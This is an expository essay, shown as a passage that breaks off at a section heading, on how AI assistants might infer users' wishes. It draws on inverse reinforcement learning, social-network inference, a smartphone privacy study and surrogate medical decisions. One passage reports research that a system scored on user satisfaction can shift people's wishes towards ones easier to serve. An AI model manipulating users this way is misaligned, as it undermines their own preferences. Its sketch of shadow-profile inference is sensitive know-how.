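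If people always choose perfectly, their behaviour identifies the best option but usually not the order of the rest. A man who orders the tart every time has not shown whether he would prefer cheese or sorbet when the tart runs out. Occasional slips are more informative. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, relates how often a person picks each option to its value. With β = 1, the difference in long-run value between two options is the natural logarithm of how many times more often the person picks one than the other. If someone picks one dessert 88 times for every 12 times they pick another, the difference is the logarithm of 88 ÷ 12, or about 2.

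Skalse and Abate prove that data from a noisily rational person determine how that person ranks every possible course of action in the circumstances where the data arose. Two ambiguities remain, but they matter only if the circumstances change.

The same behaviour can fit different wishes when a choice has effects at different times. Suppose dessert gives the man pleasure tonight, but he loses some sleep and feels the effects tomorrow, which he gives half the weight of tonight. At least three different wishes would make him order dessert 88% of the time.

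| Pleasure tonight | Cost tomorrow | Net value if tomorrow counts half | Net value if tomorrow counts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | −2 |

An assistant can't tell which of the three rows describes him, however many dinners like these it observes. But if he asks it to plan his week and to treat tomorrow as just as important as tonight, it should order dessert if the first row is correct and skip it if the third is.

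The other ambiguity arises when results are uncertain. Suppose a restaurant serves a "surprise dessert", which is chocolate or lemon with equal probability. The man's orders show only what the surprise is worth to him on average. An average of 2 could mean that chocolate is worth 4 and lemon nothing, or the reverse. The difference starts to matter when the kitchen runs out of chocolate and every surprise is lemon.

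Skalse and Abate show that two rewards that fit a person's past behaviour equally well can be as far apart as their measure of difference allows if the assistant weighs the future differently from that person, or if actions come to have even slightly different consequences. This is a worst case, and most changes will do less harm. Still, people change jobs, cities and partners, so an assistant that relies on old records will often face new circumstances.

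### When the model is wrong

A model of behaviour is *misspecified* if it does not match how people choose. Nobody has a complete theory of human decisions, so every model an assistant might use is misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate ask which errors are tolerable.

A wrong β is one of the tolerable errors. It can badly distort a posterior when there are few observations, as with the trip to the café, but with unlimited data it only stretches or shrinks the inferred values and leaves their order intact. If the assistant only needs to find the best plan, the noisily rational rule works for an even wider range of errors, as long as the person picks the best option most often and every other option at least occasionally. Weak will violates this condition because the man most often makes the choice he would rather not make.

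Errors about patience are more dangerous. Suppose the third row of the table is true, so dessert is worth −2 to the man when tomorrow counts fully. An assistant that wrongly assumes he counts tomorrow fully will see him order dessert 88% of the time and infer that it is worth +2, which fits his behaviour but has the wrong sign.

Even a small error of this kind can be enough. If the pleasure is 29, the harm tomorrow is 30 and the man gives tomorrow 90% of the weight of tonight, dessert is again worth 2 to him when he orders. With tomorrow at full weight, it is worth −1. This happens because the two values are large and nearly cancel. Such values can be arbitrarily large, so Skalse and Abate can prove that no error about patience is small enough to be safe in every case. All three standard models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much behavioural research suggests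 that people discount it *hyperbolically*, meaning that they strongly favour today over tomorrow but hardly distinguish between two consecutive days a year from now.

These proofs do not show how large the errors usually are. One negative result, about small errors in the observed behaviour, relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything, and Skalse and Abate consider such people unlikely. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. A better model of human psychology is therefore useful even if it is imperfect.

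### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem* (2024), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe a version of this mistake that developers make without assuming any theory of behaviour. They train an algorithm to predict one thing while hoping that it will identify another. A recommender system predicts clicks, although its developers hope to find out what people prefer. A program that imitates radiologists predicts the diagnoses they make in the moment, although hospitals want their considered judgement. The two can differ because people click mindlessly and tired experts make systematic errors. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms should instead work backwards from behaviour to the state of mind that produced it.

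One of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples is a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats to learn her preferences and keep the kitchen stocked. Suppose she finishes a bag of crisps whenever she works late and regrets it the next morning. A pantry that predicts her eating perfectly will always keep crisps in the house. They assume that the pantry is an ordinary appliance, so this can happen even if nobody profits from selling her the crisps.

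More accurate predictions would not help the owner, and a test of accuracy would not detect the problem. Tests of AI assistants can miss it too. Coco, for instance, counts an offer of help as right if the user accepts it, but people can accept on impulse or for convenience. Someone may accept a drafted reply to a difficult colleague because it is already on the screen, and wish an hour later that they had written their own.

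For many tasks, the gap between what people choose and what they want is probably small. Rawat and Rust describe work by Barnes and colleagues (2024), who inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Few people choose a route against their better judgement. The gap is likely to be wider for food, spending, late-night browsing and messages sent in anger, and an assistant with access to a user's phone and bank account will have records of all four.

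### Wishes that change

So far, the man's wishes have stayed fixed while the assistant tried to discover them, but real wishes change with age, company and habit, and an assistant's suggestions can change them too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes this formally. In the usual mathematics, everything that happens is evaluated with a single reward function. In the paper, the person's reward function is part of the situation, and the system's actions can change it. The same event may then be good by the person's current wishes and bad by the wishes they had in January.

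Suppose an assistant suggests a takeaway every Friday to a woman who likes to cook. In January, she values cooking at 3 and a takeaway at 1. By June the values have swapped, and her orders seem to confirm what the assistant guessed. Each takeaway is worth 2 less than cooking by her January wishes but 2 more by her June wishes, and her behaviour cannot show which wishes the assistant should have served. Such a change is not always harmful, since a friend who introduces someone to opera also changes what that person wants.

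The paper's more worrying result is that existing techniques for making AI systems act as people want may systematically encourage questionable influence. If developers score a system on user satisfaction, it can raise its score either by serving people's wishes better or by shifting those wishes towards something easier to serve.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that manipulation could be defined as pushing people into situations where their behaviour serves their own wishes very badly. Booking the pudding restaurant for a man who is trying to give up dessert would count. But applying the definition requires knowing what he wants, so an assistant that has misread his wishes could manipulate him without detecting it.

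### How people manage

Still, people infer one another's wishes every day, usually well enough. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, point out that people explain behaviour by beliefs and desires from childhood onwards. They can even infer a mental state without seeing the behaviour, as when a chewed pencil suggests that somebody was anxious. A host who watches a guest push a tart around the plate will immediately suspect that the guest took it to be polite.

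Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements and that the judgements often match. But their proof also applies to human observers, so they conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, concern which wishes are likely and what conduct is roughly sensible. The host assumes that people seldom hate what they freely choose, and that guests sometimes pretend. Everyday success is therefore good evidence that people can infer wishes, but it does not show that they can do so from behaviour alone.

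A large language model has probably learned many of the same assumptions, because its training text is full of people explaining themselves and each other. That may be why GUM could draw plausible conclusions from an inbox without an explicit theory of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument does not rule this out, since the training text contains people's judgements about what they and others want, as well as accounts of what people did.

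But people don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite Slovic and Tversky (1974), who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant that has learned one culture's assumptions may confidently misread a user from another.

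### Which remedies help

One remedy is to build psychology into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who can hold false beliefs and give too much weight to the near future. Their program inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements in a small grid world. A few actions often fit several explanations, but the program gave each a probability and could predict how plausible human subjects would find it. An assistant that treats both "enjoys dessert" and "is trying to stop" as possible is less likely to do harm than one that stores only the first.

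Economists often make a narrower assumption, fixing the value of one option in advance and measuring the others against it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues, who assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero. This let them tell apart what readers got from the current episode and what they expected from later ones. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be false and its predictions for new circumstances may fail. Economists therefore need evidence other than the fit to support the assumption.

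Experiments help when they change the consequences of a choice. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments identifies their rewards, apart from a constant that makes no difference. If the man also ate dessert at lunch, when it did not affect his sleep, an assistant could tell the three rows of the table apart. But the proof assumes a correct model of how he chooses, so an assistant could not use it to tell enjoyment from weak will. An assistant sees some of this variety anyway when its user travels or starts a new job. Creating it deliberately, for example by hiding the dessert menu to see what he does, would be an experiment on the user, which he should have to agree to first.

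Rawat and Rust also point to work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward that fits the data. An assistant can safely act on those predictions without knowing which reward is true.

Asking the man provides another kind of evidence, since he can say that he is trying to give up dessert. His answer also needs some interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) assumes that people answer in a noisily rational way when it calculates how many comparisons a system must ask for to learn several goals at once.

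More data of the same kind does not help distinguish the two explanations. Another year of restaurant bills would give a more precise estimate of how often the man orders dessert with his friends, but enjoyment would still be 2.4 times as probable as weak will. Finding out whether he is glad he ordered dessert is therefore not a reason for a developer to have an assistant read ten years of bills instead of one.

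## Inferring wishes from the people and things around someone

A man's restaurant bills can't show whether he enjoys dessert, but the people he eats with might provide a clue. Suppose two of his friends post a photograph of every tart they order, while a third has given up sugar and often mentions it. This is weak evidence about the man, even though none of it comes from him, because people tend to resemble their friends.

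A person's neighbourhood, contacts and the places they often go can be evidence of what they want. An assistant with access to someone's mail, photos and contacts already has much of this evidence. How much it can safely conclude depends on why people resemble those around them, and on how many inferences it takes to get from a friend's behaviour to the user's wish.

### Why friends resemble each other

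Similar people tend to become friends, a tendency sociologists call *homophily*. Friends also influence each other, and they often share circumstances, such as a workplace or a town with one cinema.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate these causes with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, or because Joey infected him with a parasite that suppresses fear. They might be friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges, or they might have met through a thrill-seekers' club or a shared love of roller-coasters. Or both might be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

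*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives a more ordinary example. Two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both were recently injured, and the injuries also change their weight. Someone who saw only the friendship and the weights could easily conclude that one student had influenced the other.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot separate influence from this kind of hidden similarity. Suppose thrill-seekers tend to befriend each other and to jump off bridges, but nobody has measured who is a thrill-seeker. If Joey jumped last week, he is more likely to be a thrill-seeker. So is his friend Ian, which makes Ian more likely to jump this week. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. To isolate the influence, a researcher would have to measure the relevant trait, run an experiment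 or make strong assumptions. In a careful study, Aral and colleagues (2009) compared people who matched on 46 characteristics, but Shalizi and Thomas point out that an unrecorded characteristic could still account for some of the influence the study found.

Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular shortcut for detecting influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas shared circumstances should affect both equally, so a lopsided relationship between their behaviour would suggest influence. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77% of them, the results were lopsided in the direction that suggests influence.

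As with the man's desserts, the cause of someone's behaviour matters when an assistant acts on a supposed wish instead of only predicting what the person will do. Suppose a woman goes climbing with a friend every week, and then the friend moves away. If they became friends because they both love climbing, she will probably want to continue. If she went for the friend's company, an assistant that renews her climbing gym membership wastes her money. If they went because the gym was the only place open near their office after work, neither woman's attendance was strong evidence that she liked climbing.

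Generalizations about groups have a similar weakness. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people one of two fixed traits and made friendships more common between people with the same trait. Each person started with red or black, chosen by a coin flip. The program then repeatedly picked a random person, who nearly always copied a random friend's colour. After a while, the trait predicted the colour, although neither trait inclined people towards red or black. The association could even reverse within a single run. An assistant that learned from such data that "people like this prefer red" would be right for a time and then become wrong, even though the people's traits had not changed.

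### Predicting someone's words from their contacts

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, report that 95% of the potential accuracy in predicting a person is available from that person's social ties alone. The figure is a share of the potential accuracy, so it does not mean that a program could read someone's friends and be right about that person 95% of the time.

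One study collected the public posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 accounts each user mentioned most, nearly 31 million posts in all. It estimated *predictability*, the probability that an ideal program would correctly guess a user's next word from earlier text. Predictability averaged about 53% when the earlier text was the user's own posts. Posts from eight or nine of the mentioned accounts were enough to reach the same level without the user's own posts.

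Because the data stopped at 15 contacts, Bagrow and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate where predictability would level off with more contacts. They got about 61% from the contacts alone and about 64% from the contacts and the user together. The 95% figure is 61% divided by 64%. At 61% predictability, even an ideal program that read only the contacts would get about four words in ten wrong.

Much of that 61% has nothing to do with friendship, because some English words are easy to guess whoever is writing. The researchers tested this by replacing each user's contacts with other people's contacts and, separately, by replacing the contacts' posts with random posts from the same hours. In both tests, predictability from strangers' posts levelled off at 51.2%, which is 80% of the achievable 64%. The user's real contacts add about ten percentage points, a real effect but much smaller than the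 95% figure suggests.

With only one contact, random posts from matching hours predicted the user better than posts by a random person did. Bagrow and colleagues attribute this to Twitter's role as a news source, since many people write about the same event at once. This is another effect of shared circumstances, and an assistant could get some of the same predictive benefit by checking the day's headlines, without reading posts by the user's friends.

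The gain from contacts is smaller still for an assistant that already has the user's own text. Adding the closest contact's posts raised predictability by 1.9%, and adding all 15 contacts' posts raised it by 6.9%. Leaving out the user's own posts from the last four hours, about eight on average, lowered it by 1.4%, so those few posts contributed about as much as the closest contact's entire posting history. This is a reason for an assistant to check what the user wrote today before it opens anyone else's posts.

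Users were also more predictable from contacts who often wrote to them. Contacts who posted eight times a day were 23% less informative than those who posted once a day, perhaps because frequent posters covered many topics that meant little to the user. The friend with the most material online may therefore be a poor guide to what the user wants.

People can be informative about each other without being friends. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study of nearly 6,000 active Twitter users in which Chen and colleagues compared users' friends with strangers who visited the same places. Friends were better predictors overall, but strangers sometimes did better than a small number of friends.

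None of this research measured what people wanted. Bagrow and colleagues suggest that a program could profile someone by estimating how likely they are to use particular words, such as political terms, but they did not build such profiles or check them against people's wishes. Their figures are also upper limits on what any program could achieve, not measurements of an actual program's performance. Even a certain prediction that someone will write "Arsenal" on Saturday would not show whether they want a ticket or want people to stop talking about football.

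### Profiles of people without accounts

The people around someone can also reveal facts that the person has never put online. A *shadow profile* is a profile that a social network could build of somebody without an account there.

*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) explains how a social network could infer the sexual orientation of people who have never joined it. Some users share their contact lists, which lets the network find email addresses that belong to no account and see which users know each of these non-users. The network then trains a program to predict its own members' sexual orientation, using only information about each member's friends. The researchers left out the member's own age, gender and relationship status because the network would not know these for a non-user. Finally, the network applies the program to information about each non-user's known friends.

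Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested the idea by predicting the sexual orientation and relationship status of people outside a social network. According to Scientific American, the data came from Friendster, a defunct social network. Garcia based the predictions on patterns in its members' friendships. Straight women, for instance, were more likely to be friends with men, as Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports. He tracked the network's growth and found that predictions improved as more people joined and as more of them disclosed their contact lists. The two effects multiplied, so each new member's contact list improved predictions more in a large network than in a small one.

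Garcia claims only that social networks could build such profiles, not that they do. His result matters for assistants because address books, inboxes and photo libraries contain the same kind of material. Non-users cannot prevent the inference by staying away, because other people supply the data.

But Garcia did not measure wishes either. Relationship status is a fact about someone's life. Sexual orientation is closer to a wish because it concerns whom a person is attracted to, yet it does not show whether that person wants to go on a date this weekend or stay in and read. The method works because both attributes are strongly connected to who befriends whom, while a taste for dessert may have hardly any such connection.

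### Correlations do not chain

An assistant usually has to take two steps to infer a user's wish from a friend. The friend's purchases may resemble the user's, and the user's purchases may reflect the user's wishes. Even if both are true, the friend's purchases may not reflect the user's wishes.

A *correlation* is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relationship. If A and B have correlation *a*, and B and C have correlation *b*, the correlation between A and C must lie between these limits:

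ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With both correlations at 0.7, the first part is 0.49 and the square root is 0.51. The correlation between A and C can therefore be anything from about −0.02 to 1, so A and C may be uncorrelated even though both correlate strongly with B.

A LessWrong post, *when is correlation transitive*, derives the limits by treating each quantity as an arrow, so that the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If B's arrow is 46 degrees from A's and C's is 46 degrees from B's, then C's could point the same way as A's or be at slightly more than a right angle to it. *On The Positive Definiteness of Polarity Coincidence Correlation Coefficient Matrix* (2009) derives the same limits algebraically from the requirement that three correlations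 be mathematically consistent.

The worst case can occur in ordinary circumstances. Suppose Anna watches half her films with her brother and half with her husband, and lets each of them choose. Her viewing history could correlate at about 0.7 with each man's taste even if their tastes have nothing in common. An assistant that inferred the brother's taste from the husband's because both resemble Anna's would be guessing.

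If two of the correlations are strong enough, the third must be positive. When both are 0.9, for example, it must be at least 0.62. But the correlations between people and their purchases, or between friends, are often weak, and if both are 0.3, the third can be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

An assistant might hope that the correlation falls in the middle of the range, as it does in the simplest model, where A is related to C only through B. The correlation between A and C is then the product of the other two, so 0.7 and 0.7 give 0.49, and a third step at 0.7 would reduce it to 0.34. Information is still lost at every step, and the assistant needs separate evidence that A is related to C only through B. The studies of Twitter and Friendster don't provide that evidence, because they measured how people relate to their contacts and left out the step from a person's behaviour to their wishes.

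### The concert receipt

An assistant can also go wrong in a single step if the wish is rare. Google's example of the user who bought heavy-metal tickets for his brother shows how this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people like heavy metal, and that 30% of these fans have a receipt for a heavy-metal concert in their mail. So do 2% of everyone else, because they bought a present or went along with a friend.

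| Out of 10,000 people | Fans | Others | Share who are fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Has a concert receipt | 150 | 190 | 44% |
| Has a receipt, and a brother's birthday is near the concert | 15 | 95 | 14% |

A receipt is 15 times as common among fans as among non-fans, so it is strong evidence by most standards. But non-fans outnumber fans 19 to 1, so someone with a receipt is still more likely not to be a fan. The 5% is the *base rate*, the share of people in general who have the wish, and serves as the prior here. An assistant that ignores it will suggest concerts to many people who don't like the music.

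The last row adds the brother's birthday, which falls near the concert. If fans usually buy tickets for themselves, that timing is a coincidence, so the table assumes it occurs for 10% of fans with receipts. Many non-fans with receipts were buying presents, so the table assumes 50% for them. The birthday lowers the probability that the user is a fan from 44% to 14%. At 44%, whether an assistant should suggest a concert, ask a question or do nothing depends on how much harm a mistake would do, but at 14% the user is probably not a fan.

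The brother's birthday corrected the guess. If the assistant could have used only information about its user, it would have known about the receipt but not the birthday, and would have stayed at 44%. So a rule against using details about a user's associates in an inference can make the assistant more likely to misjudge the user.

Sometimes the user's own records could correct the mistake instead. Suppose 90% of fans had played some heavy metal in the past month, compared with 10% of non-fans. If the assistant found the receipt but no such listening, the probability that the user is a fan would be 8%, lower than it was with the birthday, and the assistant would not need to know about the brother. This works only if the listening history belongs to the user alone. Venkatachary notes that households often share accounts for services such as YouTube, and that Gemini may then mistake one member's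 preferences for another's.

Friends' tastes affect the base rate. If the user's close friends go to heavy-metal festivals, an assistant might reasonably start from 20% rather than 5%. The same receipt then raises the estimate to 79%, or to 43% when combined with the birthday. These are large changes, and the assistant would have made them for no good reason if the "friends" were just colleagues who shared a group chat.

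### Google's list of errors

Google's published list of Gemini's known errors includes several more cases in which Gemini draws a wrong conclusion from a genuine record, but it doesn't include how often they occur. Woodward describes a user with hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course. Gemini might assume that the user loves golf, when the user goes because of a son. The photographs are good evidence of a wish, but that wish concerns the son. As with the restaurant bills, more of the same evidence would not correct the mistake.

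Gemini can also miss the end of a relationship. Venkatachary gives the example of Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Years of mail and photographs support the suggestion, while the separation might be mentioned in only one message or never written down. The same problem arises after a death in the family, when a cheerful suggestion could do much more harm than a bad restaurant tip.

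Gemini sometimes gets relationships wrong. It can mistake a mother for a grandmother because an email is ambiguous, or label a sibling as a friend. Such a mistake could spoil the correction in the concert example, because an assistant that had labeled the brother a friend might give less weight to his birthday. Gemini may also treat a confirmation email as proof that something happened. If the user bought the first book in a series and returned it the next day, Gemini could still recommend the second.

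Gemini can make other errors on the list even when it has correctly identified the person and their tastes. A user who likes coffee shops asks for an Australia itinerary and gets one built around coffee. Another, who has a marathon coming up, asks what kind of socks to buy and gets only running socks. These are cases of *over-personalization*, in which the assistant lets what it knows or guesses about a user shape an answer where that information is irrelevant or unwelcome. Wider access to data would not have improved the advice about socks, because it would only have given Gemini more facts to overuse.

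Users can correct Gemini, but Venkatachary acknowledges that it sometimes fails to apply their corrections, especially when a later request is ambiguous. A user who has told it "I don't usually eat steak" may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. This failure is harder to excuse than the others because a user's explicit statement is much better evidence than an old receipt.

### What a phone reveals about its owner and everyone else

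Google's list shows what kinds of mistakes occur, and *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI system makes them on real phones. The researchers built an app called PRIVA-SEE to imitate what an advertising company might infer if users gave it common permissions. 465 US adults used the app on their own phones.

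The app collected up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar events and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photographs. It favoured photographs likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and those in folders with names like "private" or "secret". Two of Meta's Llama models then searched the data for sensitive facts about politics, health, relationships and habits. A further step picked the five inferences per person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants rated each one for accuracy and for how comfortable they were with it.

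The inferences often extended beyond the phone's owner. Radway and colleagues classified them by subject, and one inference could have several.

| Subject of the inference | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| The user | 70.3% |
| The user or someone close to them | 23.9% |
| A family member or a relationship | 9.6% |
| A child | 2.2% |
| Someone else | 0.8% |

The categories overlap, so their shares can't be added up. If every inference had at least one subject, between about 30% and 37% of inferences concerned or might have concerned an associate. One inference was that a user's sister-in-law was pregnant, which the system worked out from a calendar entry for an ultrasound. Another was that someone in the family had cancer. About 2% of all inferences contained the name of a user, friend or relative.

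Many of the system's inferences were about "you or someone close to you", which suggests it could not tell whom the evidence was about. A user might have a contact at a rheumatology centre for their own care, for a parent's, or because a neighbour needs lifts there. An assistant that books appointments or chooses a restaurant has to know which person it is, but this hardly matters to an advertiser, because any of them might lead the user to buy something.

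#### How often the inferences were right

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate, and were undecided about the rest. Radway and colleagues compare these results favourably with those of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, whose guesses about a person's gender and age bracket were right 24.4% of the time in an earlier study. The comparison is loose because the brokers had to answer a fixed question, while PRIVA-SEE could choose what to infer.

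The wording also made some inferences easier to get right. An inference about "you or someone close to you" is true if it fits anyone in a fairly large group. Other inferences were general enough to fit a great many people, for example that a participant was a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income. But Radway and colleagues had little computing power and allowed only three minutes for each person. They argue that a large company could do better, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

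An accurate inference could also rest on poor reasoning. In one example that Radway and colleagues list as accurate, the system concluded that a user belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived in the area. In another, it inferred from the local population that a user was probably Hispanic or Latino. The same reasoning would be wrong about any neighbour who was an exception, so a correct answer for one user is little evidence that the method is reliable.

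#### Why they were wrong

Radway and colleagues also asked participants what was wrong with the inaccurate inferences and with the system's explanations for them. The most common problem, in 33.3% of cases, was a wrong assumption about income. For example, the system might assume that someone was well off because their neighbourhood was. The study had an unusually large share of people on low incomes, so this figure would probably be lower in a more typical group. Wrong timing accounted for 18.7%, often because something was no longer true of the participant.

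In 11.9% of cases, the system inferred something true but attributed it to the wrong person. It saw photographs of a person beside a horse and concluded that the user probably owned or rode one, but the person was the user's daughter. Another participant explained that her husband, not she, had a moderately high income. These are the same mistakes as the brother's concert tickets and the son's golf, but this study measured how often they occurred. In a further 4.5% of cases, the system confused the relationship between two people, and in 3.5% it assumed that the user was closer to someone than they were.

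Almost all of PRIVA-SEE's inferences were about facts and traits. Location was the largest category, at 24.7%, followed by activities and finances at over 17% each, while interests made up 9.3%. The study therefore shows how well an AI system can describe a person's life from a phone. Inferring what the person would like an assistant to do with that information would take another uncertain step.

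#### Accuracy and comfort

Participants tended to be more comfortable with more accurate inferences, though the correlation was weak (0.26). They were somewhat or very comfortable with accurate inferences 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those they rated extremely inaccurate. Some disliked errors because of who else might believe them. One person whose income the system had overestimated did not want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake.

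When an accurate inference made people uncomfortable, 65.3% of the explanations mentioned that the subject was sensitive or private. People may therefore not welcome an inference even when it is accurate. After the study, participants were less comfortable than before with giving a social media app access to their photographs, calendar, location or contacts. The fall was largest for photographs and smallest for contacts, which they had been reluctant to share from the start. The size of these changes is uncertain because about half of the eligible people Radway and colleagues approached never took part, and those who did may have guessed that the researchers hoped to hear about privacy worries.

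All the comfort ratings came from the phones' owners, and nobody asked the sister-in-law or the daughter with the horse. Whether an inference wrongs the person it concerns is a separate question, which at least one owner considered. The system had correctly connected this owner with the field of addiction recovery, and the owner worried that the inference might expose other people in their life who were in recovery and did not want it known.

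## What medicine has learned from guessing patients' wishes

The people who tried PRIVA-SEE could mark each inference about themselves right or wrong. Doctors often have to act on guesses that the patient can't check, because the patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. A *surrogate*, most often a close relative, usually decides for the others. Researchers have measured for decades how well surrogates guess what patients want, and more recently have studied whether a computer could do better.

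### Two standards for deciding

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had left no *advance directive*, a document that records which treatments a person would want. Her husband and parents disagreed strongly about what she would have chosen.

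If S had written an advance directive that covered her situation, her doctors should have followed it. Without one, the usual rule is *substituted judgment*, under which the surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient's preferences to do that applies the *best-interests standard* and chooses whatever would be best for the patient. Not every country ranks the standards this way, and UK legislation combines them. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) want to use predictions in best-interests decisions too, because preferences matter under both standards.

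*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment has two parts. One is the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able. The other is the moral claim that the surrogate ought to act on the answer. Studies of accuracy address only the factual question.

### How often relatives guess right

Researchers cannot compare a surrogate's decision with the wishes of someone in a coma, so they put hypothetical cases to patients who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a typical case, in which a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. The real patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate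 separately predicts the answer.

A year earlier, the same three researchers had reviewed 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006). The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Across 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

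Surrogates' accuracy varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists agreement rates from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, accuracy ranged from 17% in one scenario to 97% in another. The same review includes two small studies in which discussion did seem to help, so the evidence is less settled than the 2006 result suggests. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites earlier research suggesting that discussing end-of-life wishes mainly makes surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know what the patient wants.

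High agreement can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke.

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts "wants it" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts "refuses it" | 4 | 1 |

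The surrogates were right in 192 cases, or 96%. But someone who had never met the patients and always said "wants it" would have been right in 195. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement surrogates would reach if they said "wants it" as often but knew nothing about their own patient. Here it is 95.1%, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In another of the study's scenarios, kappa was −0.02. This helps explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* can describe surrogates as no more reliable than chance even though the average in the 2006 review was 68%. Surrogates clearly do better than a coin toss,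 but they may do no better than someone who knows only what most people want.

### Projection and other errors

A surrogate can go wrong by *projection*, assuming that the patient wants what the surrogate would want. Suppose that 70% of people would refuse a treatment, and that spouses' wishes are unrelated. Husbands who predict their own choice for their wives will be right 58% of the time, because both spouses would refuse in 49% of couples and both would accept in 9%. If the husbands always predicted refusal instead, they would be right 70% of the time. Projection is more accurate only if spouses agree more than 70% of the time.

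Some surrogates choose what they think is best for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. It also cites a review which found that family members predicted better when researchers told them to use substituted judgment. Surrogates' focus on well-being may therefore explain part of the gap between their predictions and patients' wishes.

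Patients' wishes also change. One review estimates that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a daughter who accurately remembers what her father said three years ago can still be wrong about what he wants now. Even asking a patient who recovers would not always show whether the surrogate guessed correctly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a patient who regains capacity may answer differently than they would have before the illness.

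### Predicting from population data

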